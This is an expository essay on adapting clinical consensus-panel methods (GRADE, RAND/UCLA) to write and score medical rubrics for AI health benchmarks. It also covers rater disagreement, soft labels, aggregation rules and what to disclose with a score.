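GRADE panels often reach a conclusion by discussion, but some need a vote. *Use of GRADE grid to reach decisions on clinical practice guidelines* (Jaeschke and colleagues, 2008) describes how an international panel on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, settled its disagreements. Members voted anonymously on a five-point scale from "definitely do it" to "definitely don't do it". The panel made a recommendation only if at least 50% favoured one side and fewer than 20% favoured the other. It called the recommendation strong only if at least 70% of the votes were for "strong".

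These are the votes on four treatments. The last column applies the panel's thresholds to them:

| Treatment | Strongly for | Weakly for | Neutral | Weakly against | Strongly against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids, if other treatment has not restored blood pressure | 5 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | weak, for |
| Steroids, if it has | 0 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 | none |
| Antibiotics to prevent infection in patients on ventilators | 0 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 | none |
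| Activated protein C, if the risk of death is high | 6 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | weak, for |

Everyone on the panel supported the first use of steroids, but only 24% wanted a strong recommendation, so the panel made a weak one. The steroid subcommittee had proposed strong recommendations on both steroid questions, one for and one against. The panel split nine to nine on preventive antibiotics, so it made no recommendation.

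The second vote on steroids shows how easily a panel can apply its own rule loosely. Of the 21 members, 57% were against using steroids and 24% were in favour, which exceeded the 20% limit for making a recommendation. Jaeschke and colleagues nevertheless describe the two votes on steroids as a clear preference for weak recommendations. They also acknowledge that most of them had voted, which may have influenced their favourable view of the voting process.

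A rubric panel could use the same ballot to decide what kind of criterion to write. A strong recommendation would become a criterion about what the response advises, such as "tells the parent to call an ambulance". A weak recommendation would become a criterion about how the response handles the choice. For the patient doing well on warfarin, it could be "explains that switching would mean fewer blood tests but might not prevent more strokes, and asks which matters more to the patient". The response would earn the same points whichever drug it leaned towards.

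GRADE supports this translation. Jaeschke and colleagues suggest that hospitals can judge doctors on whether they follow strong recommendations, but for weak ones should judge them on whether they discussed the options. If a recommendation is weak because the evidence is poor, and not because patients differ, "says that the evidence is limited" would be a better criterion.

### Keeping a record of dissent

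The sepsis panel's published table shows that five members wanted steroids and 12 did not. The Evidence to Decision form has space beside each judgment for votes and the discussion behind them, and panels must also justify the final recommendation. A Swiss website based on a RAND panel went further and showed the spread of ratings for each type of back patient. For one type, the nine ratings ranged from 5 to 9.

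A rubric could include a similar record for each contested criterion, with each group's votes and the minority's reason in a sentence or two. An entry might read, "Clinicians voted 14 to 6 for the criterion, and parents voted 11 to 9 against it. Most parents thought that advising a visit the same day would frighten people whose child had a cold." Someone using the rubric where the nearest doctor is three hours away could then see which criterion to reconsider. Votes without reasons would be much less useful, because they don't show whether the objection applies there.

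Publishing names as well could discourage votes that serve someone's financial interests, but it could also discourage honest ones. The sepsis panel kept its votes anonymous and relied on a balanced membership to limit conflicts of interest. Giving reasons without names seems a sensible compromise for a mixed panel.

### How much the panel's membership matters

Clinicians who perform a procedure tend to rate it more favourably. Coulter and colleagues (1995), in *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels*, compared two nine-member panels on spinal manipulation for low back pain. One had only chiropractors, who perform the treatment, and the other also included medical doctors. Both panels rated it inappropriate more often than appropriate, but the all-chiropractor panel was more likely to rate it appropriate.

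This is only one pair of panels, but the pattern is common. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, reviewed 22 studies that compared people within a panel and 30 that compared panels. Specialty was the only characteristic of members or panels with much general evidence of an effect. They also found that people whose work is subject to a performance standard criticise that standard more than others do, which is a reason to be careful about letting a developer's staff vote on the rubric for their own model. They recommend panels with several specialties because these panels can consider a wider range of opinions.

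Even panels with the same mix of specialties can reach different verdicts. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse* of medical procedures, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) drew three nine-member panels at random from the same list of nominated experts and had them rate the same cases. They did this for operations to restore blood flow to the heart and again for hysterectomy, the removal of the womb:

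| Question | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Is the heart operation inappropriate? | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Is the heart operation necessary? | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 70–88% | 0.51 |

Raw agreement on inappropriate heart operations is very high, but the kappa is no better than for hysterectomy. This would happen if the panels called very few heart operations inappropriate, just as nearly all the dogs passed their eye examinations. When Shekelle and colleagues applied the ratings to real patients, the share of operations classed as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, so it could be twice as high under one panel's ratings as under another's. The share classed as necessary varied by only 20%.

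If the same is true of rubrics, panels will agree more about what a response must include than about what it should lose points for. That would be a problem for HealthBench's many penalties, although evidence from a single heart procedure is weak support for that prediction. Shekelle and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for comparing groups of patients but should not determine an individual's care by itself. By analogy, one panel's rubric may be good enough to compare two models over thousands of responses but not to decide whether a particular response is safe.

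The best evidence that RAND panels are right, and not just consistent, comes from surgery to clear the arteries in the neck. A panel rated it in 1984, when there had been only one randomised trial. According to Fitch and colleagues, six later trials confirmed the ratings for 44 types of patient and contradicted none. Those 44 types covered about 30% of the operations performed at the time, so the ratings that applied to most operations remained untested.

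### What patients change

There is much less evidence about patients on panels than about specialists. The study by Herman and colleagues offers only indirect evidence, because it tested the effect of giving panels information about patients, not of adding patients to them. In 2015, two panels of clinicians and researchers rated spinal treatments for chronic back and neck pain. Nearly three years later, the study team told the panelists what a large group of chiropractic patients wanted. The patients strongly preferred these treatments, and 84% said avoiding surgery was very or extremely important to their choice.

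Most panel members said that patients' preferences could in principle change their ratings. But the back pain panel changed only 8 of 7,200 ratings because of them, and the neck pain panel changed 162 of 8,184, or 2%. Some members said that the individual patient's preferences should count, not the average. That objection is fair, and GRADE panels make weak recommendations for the same reason. It also suggests that summarizing patients' preferences for clinicians is a poor substitute for letting patients vote.

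Some guideline panels do give patient representatives a vote. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* describes a 14-member panel, including five patient representatives, that rated recommendations on how to help people understand clinical studies before they agree to take part. After the first round, the panel had rated 34 recommendations appropriate and 19 uncertain. There was no similar panel without patients, so we can't tell which of these results the five representatives changed.

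The five patient representatives had enough seats to block a recommendation. The panel called a recommendation appropriate only if at most four members rated it outside the range that contained the median. If all five representatives rated it 6 or lower and everyone else rated it 7 or higher, it would be uncertain. Under the usual RAND rule, the five could also block it, but only by rating it 3 or lower. A rubric panel that wants patients to have this power should give them at least a third of the seats (three of nine or five of 15).

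### From a few questions to thousands of grades

Guideline methods are slow mainly because of the preparation. Fitch and colleagues estimate that a new evidence review takes at least six months. The rating itself can be fast. Herman and colleagues report that members of the back pain panel rated 900 cases at home in two to three hours, or about ten seconds each. They could do this because all the cases concerned the same treatment, and each differed from the one before by only a detail or two.

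A general health rubric has no such structure. HealthBench's conversations cover many subjects, and separate evidence reviews for even 100 of them would take one person about 50 years of work. The conversations also leave out facts that a RAND case would specify. Members of the sepsis panel needed up to two minutes to complete the ballot for each question, after hearing the evidence. At two minutes each, voting on HealthBench's 48,562 criteria would take every panel member about 1,600 hours.

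Those hours would cover only the choice of criteria. Someone would then have to check every response against them, and repeat this for each new model. RAND studies divide the work the same way. The panel decides which patients should have an operation, and other people compare those decisions with thousands of medical records. The method is therefore a better model for writing a rubric than for applying it.

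The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method can also work for test material. In *Utility of RAND/UCLA appropriateness method in validating multiple-choice questions on ECG*, a nine-member panel used it to check exam questions about heart tracings. According to that study, most earlier studies of exam questions that used other consensus methods had fewer than five panel members. Checking whether an exam question is fair is similar to checking whether a criterion belongs in a rubric, although an exam question has an answer key.

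A developer could use a panel for the few criteria that affect the most scores. Voting on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria would take little more than an hour, not counting time for evidence and discussion. For subjects on which ordinary graders often disagree, such as when a feverish toddler needs a doctor, the panel could write one rule that covers all the conversations about that subject. Individual graders or an LLM judge would apply the rules and return the cases that didn't fit to the panel.

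Even careful panels contradict themselves when they make many decisions, so someone should check the rules against each other. A Spanish panel on heart operations found about 90 possible inconsistencies among some 2,000 ratings, most of them in borderline cases where the verdict had depended on one or two members' ratings. A rubric would have the same problem if it required a same-day visit for a mild fever but not for a severe one. A program can find many such contradictions, but clinicians have to decide which ones have a medical explanation.

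## Reporting the disagreement instead of one score

Guideline panels can publish their votes beside a recommendation. Benchmark designers more often reduce the grades on each item to one verdict and publish only the total. Suppose 15 raters find a criterion met by 15 to 0 in one response and by 8 to 7 in another. A majority vote gives both responses full points, so the score hides the difference. Keeping the individual grades takes little extra work and lets anyone combine them later under whatever rule suits their purpose, which is impossible if only the verdicts are kept.

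A single reference verdict can also make a good rater look bad. If half of all qualified raters would find a criterion met, another expert will match the recorded verdict about half the time, as often as a coin flip would. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the "correct" answer is a majority opinion, as it often is in medicine, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random.

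One argument for a single score is that people use scores to make a single choice. A developer either releases a model or doesn't, a hospital buys one product, and training requires one reward for each response. Delaying the choice means keeping the current model in use. If a report gives several conflicting scores, a salesperson can quote the highest. Some disagreement is also just error. If a response misstates which symptoms need urgent care and 12 of 15 raters fail to notice, reporting that "80% found it correct" makes a mistake look like a reasonable opinion.

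Most of this supports having a decision rule, not discarding the grades. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) keep the whole distribution of grades until someone has to decide, and then apply a cut-off, which they describe as a policy choice. In the fever example, 80% of raters found criterion A met, so it passes with a cut-off of 50% and fails with one of 90%. The objection about error still applies, because most raters can be wrong whatever the cut-off.

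### A score for each group

The simplest way to show the disagreement is to score the response separately for each group. The fever response then gets these scores, first by majority vote within each group and then with partial credit for the share who found each criterion met:

| Group | Majority vote | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 clinicians | 5/13 = 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 3 patients | 8/13 = 0.62 | 0.74 |
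| 9 community raters | 8/13 = 0.62 | 0.68 |
| All 15 | 8/13 = 0.62 | 0.67 |

Different readers can use different rows. A hospital may care most about the clinicians' view of dangerous advice, while a patients' charity may care more about whether patients understood the response. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) similarly argues for recommending a small portfolio of models instead of one overall winner, because a single ranking can hide groups with opposite preferences.

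Totals can hide disagreement too. With partial credit, the clinicians' 0.59 and the community raters' 0.68 look close, although the two groups reach opposite verdicts on both criteria. The most valuable criteria therefore need their own rows. Small groups also produce unstable scores. If one clinician changed their grade on criterion A to "met", the clinicians' majority score would rise from 0.38 to 1.

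### Soft labels

A soft label replaces a single verdict with the share of raters who chose each grade. Criterion A has a soft label of 0.80 and criterion B has one of 0.47. On B, "a worried parent can understand and act on it", that share reflects how people received the response. On A, readers can easily mistake it for the probability that the response is correct. With the accuracies assumed earlier for the weighted vote, the same 15 grades gave only a 60% chance that the response states the urgent signs correctly.

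Soft labels also allow a fairer test of an LLM judge. Let p be the share of raters who found a criterion met, and q the share that the judge predicts. A common measure of the error is cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Lower is better. Manhattan distance is simpler and adds up the errors in the two shares, which for a yes-or-no grade comes to 2 × |p − q|. Here are three judges' predictions for criterion A, where p is 0.80:

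| Judge's prediction | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.38 |

The overconfident judge scores worst on cross-entropy because it assigned almost no probability to a grade that three raters gave. On Manhattan distance, the same judge scores better than the one that predicted an even split. The choice of measure can therefore change which judge a developer picks.

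Another problem with cross-entropy is that a perfect prediction scores zero only if the raters are unanimous. A judge that correctly predicts an even split gets 0.69, while one that predicts 0.60 for a unanimous "met" gets a better (lower) score of 0.51. Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024), in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, found that cross-entropy can give paradoxical results and that Manhattan distance is more intuitive when there are two labels.

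The grades may also misrepresent what raters think, because a clinician who finds both "met" and "not met" reasonable still has to choose one. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. When they tested five commercial models as judges of toxic language, the usual validation method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their approach picked.

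### Predicting disagreement

Learning with Disagreements is a series of competitions for systems that predict how people will disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third, which 15 teams entered. Its four datasets cover sarcasm, irony, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence implies another. Teams could predict the soft label for each item, each annotator's label, or both. The organisers replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance and, for ratings on a scale, Wasserstein distance, which counts a near miss as a smaller error than a distant one.

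On irony, the dataset with the most items, the gains were modest. The best system's predicted shares were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that gave every item the same distribution. It got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label. Results were far better on sentence implication, where the error rate was 12.4% and the baseline's was 34.5%. But the same four people labelled that whole dataset, and the leading systems used their written explanations, which probably made the task much easier.

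The three teams with the best overall results first predicted each annotator's labels, then derived the soft labels from those. Giving the winning system examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped a great deal, while age, gender and similar details had almost no effect. Nationality and ethnicity did help some smaller models. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition can't show whether such a system could predict the grades of a patient who wasn't in its training data.

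### Skin conditions with no certain diagnosis

Disagreement also makes an accuracy score uncertain, even when there is a right answer. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, measured this with AI systems that identify skin conditions from photographs. Several dermatologists had listed the likely diagnoses for each case, choosing from 419 conditions. The usual evaluation merges their lists into one top diagnosis and treats it as the truth. Stutz and colleagues did this instead:

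1. They assumed a level of reliability for the dermatologists.
2. They used a statistical model to draw 1,000 sets of diagnosis probabilities that were plausible given the lists.
3. They scored each AI system against the top diagnosis in every draw, counting it as right if that diagnosis was among its three guesses.

At medium reliability, accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws. The top diagnosis was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. The usual method tended to overestimate performance. The ranking of the four systems changed when they also had to identify the second and third most likely conditions.

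Scoring against a single answer can hide a difference between systems. In one case, the most likely diagnosis varied between draws from haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, to melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Both systems compared on this case included haemangioma among their three guesses, but only one included melanoma. An evaluation that accepted only haemangioma would have rated them equally good. Under one of the statistical models, the system that left out melanoma matched the top diagnosis in 70% of draws, while the other matched it in all of them.

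The 4 points are the gap between the highest and lowest of 1,000 draws, so a typical error would be smaller. The result also depends on the assumed reliability, which the researchers varied because they couldn't determine it. Still, developers often choose between models whose scores differ by less than 4 points.

The same group found a related problem with lists of possible diagnoses. In *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), Stutz, Roy and colleagues adjusted such lists to contain the voted diagnosis 72% of the time. Coverage fell short of that target by an average of 10% when measured against the experts' own annotations.

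### Cases on which physicians split

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the kind of question criterion A raises, which is how urgently someone needs care. It has 914 cases and four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, and go to the emergency department now. Twenty emergency physicians provided the levels for 667 cases, with five physicians judging each case independently. A physician could choose two neighbouring levels if both were defensible.

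The researchers put the 217 cases with the most disagreement in a separate "ambiguous" set and measured accuracy only on clear cases. Krippendorff's alpha for the physicians' ratings was 0.863 in the consensus set and 0.041 in the ambiguous set. Sorting cases by agreement guarantees a gap, but an alpha of 0.041 means the physicians' agreement on the ambiguous cases was barely better than chance. Of the 362 cases from patients' Reddit posts, 37% were ambiguous.

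Twelve models, since overtaken by newer ones, chose the right level in 53% to 85% of the clear cases. In the ambiguous cases, no model's spread of answers closely matched the physicians'. The average Wasserstein distance was between 0.82 and 0.96, or nearly one full level of urgency. Some of that is sampling noise, because each case had only five physicians and five answers from each model. Even if the physicians and a model were both evenly split between the same two neighbouring levels, and each answer gave a single level, samples of five would differ by about 0.25 on average.

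Matching the spread of physicians' judgments makes more sense for an LLM judge that stands in for a panel than for a chatbot. A chatbot that matched it could send half of the people with identical symptoms to hospital and tell the rest to stay at home. It might do better to explain the uncertainty or ask for the missing fact.

A small follow-up suggests that physicians can agree on what makes a case hard without agreeing on the answer. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings and asked it to identify why they disagreed and choose a level. A physician who reviewed 20 of the most ambiguous cases rated GPT-5.4's explanations 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with its chosen level in only ten cases and with the panel's median in six. For such cases, a sentence explaining why the raters disagreed may be more useful than the median.

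### Dropping or flagging contested criteria

Some designers prefer to leave out contested criteria. Under the one-third rule for "uncertain" grades, the fever response would lose criterion B. If a split within any one group is enough to make a criterion contested, A is contested too, and no criteria are left to score.

Dropping B removes the only criterion about whether parents can use the response, and most of the parents thought the response failed it. The colorectal surgery survey shows the same risk with real patients. Among participants who saw only their own group's ratings, requiring both groups to agree would have removed five outcomes that patients wanted and professionals didn't.

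Raters can also disagree about criteria that matter for safety. Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's physicians disagreed in 30.0% of cases about seeking missing context and 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, compared with 19.2% of cases about expressing uncertainty. Removing every contested case would therefore remove about a quarter of the cases about when to send someone to hospital.

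Flagging the disputed points loses less information, because a reader can still work out that the full score is 8/13 if the response fails B and 13/13 if it meets B.

### Ranges across rules

A range shows how much a score depends on the aggregation rule. The four rules first applied to the fever response gave it scores from 0 to 13/13, the whole scale, so nobody can rank it against the second response in that example without first justifying the choice of rule.

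Whole models can be easier to separate. Suppose three models have these average scores over many conversations:

| Aggregation rule | Model K | Model L | Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Majority of the clinicians alone | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Clinicians and patients divide the criteria | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| A majority in any one group is enough | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

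The ranking depends on comparisons within each row, not on whether the ranges overlap. K's range (0.55–0.78) overlaps with L's (0.45–0.72), but K is ahead of both other models in every row, so it ranks firmly first. L beats M under two rules and loses under the other two, so a careful ranking would not place either above the other.

The leads also have to be larger than chance would produce. One check is to redraw the conversations and raters at random many times and call a lead firm only if it holds in at least 95% of the redraws under every rule.

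Outside medicine, changing the scoring rule also alters some rankings and not others. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) recalculated a ranking of language models under several scoring rules. The same four models stayed at the top and the same two at the bottom, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. *DashArena* (2026), a test of building data dashboards, ranked eight models identically under three rules, but even with that agreement, small samples of tasks couldn't separate the models in the middle. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) likewise finds that close ranks often don't justify naming a winner. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends confidence intervals for the ranks themselves, so that a model might be reported as "second to fourth".

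Someone still has to decide which voting rules are defensible and publish the list in advance, as they would with a single rule. If the list included enough eccentric rules, no pair of models would be ranked.

### How many raters a distribution needs

Estimating how raters split takes more people than finding a majority. With only two graders per case, as is usual in HealthBench, a criterion on which opinion is evenly divided will look uncontested half of the time:

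| Raters | Chance that an even split looks unanimous | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| 25 | almost 0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.05 |

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli took items labeled by 100 annotators each and trained models on smaller samples of those labels. Models needed about 10 annotators per item to learn the distribution of labels, but 20 to 50 to learn which items cause the most disagreement.

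With a fixed budget, more raters per response means fewer responses. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this choice using statistics from real datasets. They looked for the smallest number of ratings that could reliably distinguish a model that answers as people do from a noisier copy:

| Data and measure | Total ratings | Raters per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
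| Chatbot safety, matching the majority | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chatbot safety, matching the distribution | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
| Toxic comments, matching the majority | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments, matching the distribution | 1,000 | 120 | about 8 |

Matching the distribution took fewer ratings in total, but they were concentrated on very few items. The smaller total is encouraging for an evaluation budget, but it doesn't justify testing a health chatbot on only six conversations, because the simulation adds noise at the same rate to every item, while a real model might handle fevers well and drug interactions badly. The advice in Korn and Welty's *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) is easier to follow. They say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results that reflect the range of opinion often need more than ten.

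Other work suggests using more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even with 1,000 items, a comparison based on average error needed at least 25 raters per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for the effect of each person's habits on all the items they rate, which raised the best number from 40 to 100 for chatbot safety and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments.

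When the goal is instead to rank models, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The two kinds of advice are compatible because a ranking averages over items, which partly cancels out errors on individual items.

The same reasoning applies to group scores. If 300 patients each grade a different response, their average can be fairly precise even though we learn almost nothing about any one response. Three patients grading 100 responses each would produce just as many grades, but the average would still reflect the habits of three people.

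Measuring the full distribution for several groups is expensive. If ten raters from each of three groups grade 11 criteria, each response needs 330 grades, and 100 responses need 33,000. That is more than half as many as OpenAI collected from physicians to check HealthBench's judge. A cheaper design would collect one or two grades per group on every criterion for every response, and ten or more per group on a random sample of responses and on the criteria worth the most points.

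### What to disclose

The choice of summary can change a ranking, so readers need to know what it was. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models by their internal activity, found that some rankings barely changed between the mean, the median and the maximum but did change with the minimum. A published score should come with at least this information:

- **Who rated.** The number of people in each group, how the researchers recruited them, and any ties they have to the developer.
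- **How many rated each response.** The number from each group, and whether the same people rated many responses.
- **Which rule.** The weights, the cut-offs, the treatment of ties and contested criteria, and whether the researchers chose all of these before seeing the results.
- **The result under the main alternative.** This should be the rule that a reasonable critic would have chosen, along with each group's own score and its margin of error.

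The disclosure for the fever response could read: "Three clinicians, three parents and nine members of the public graded this response. A criterion counts as met if most of the 15 find it met, which gives a score of 0.62. If only the clinicians decided, the score would be 0.38, because two of the three think the response gets the urgent signs wrong." Also publishing each rater's grades, with a code instead of a name, would let readers apply a different rule.
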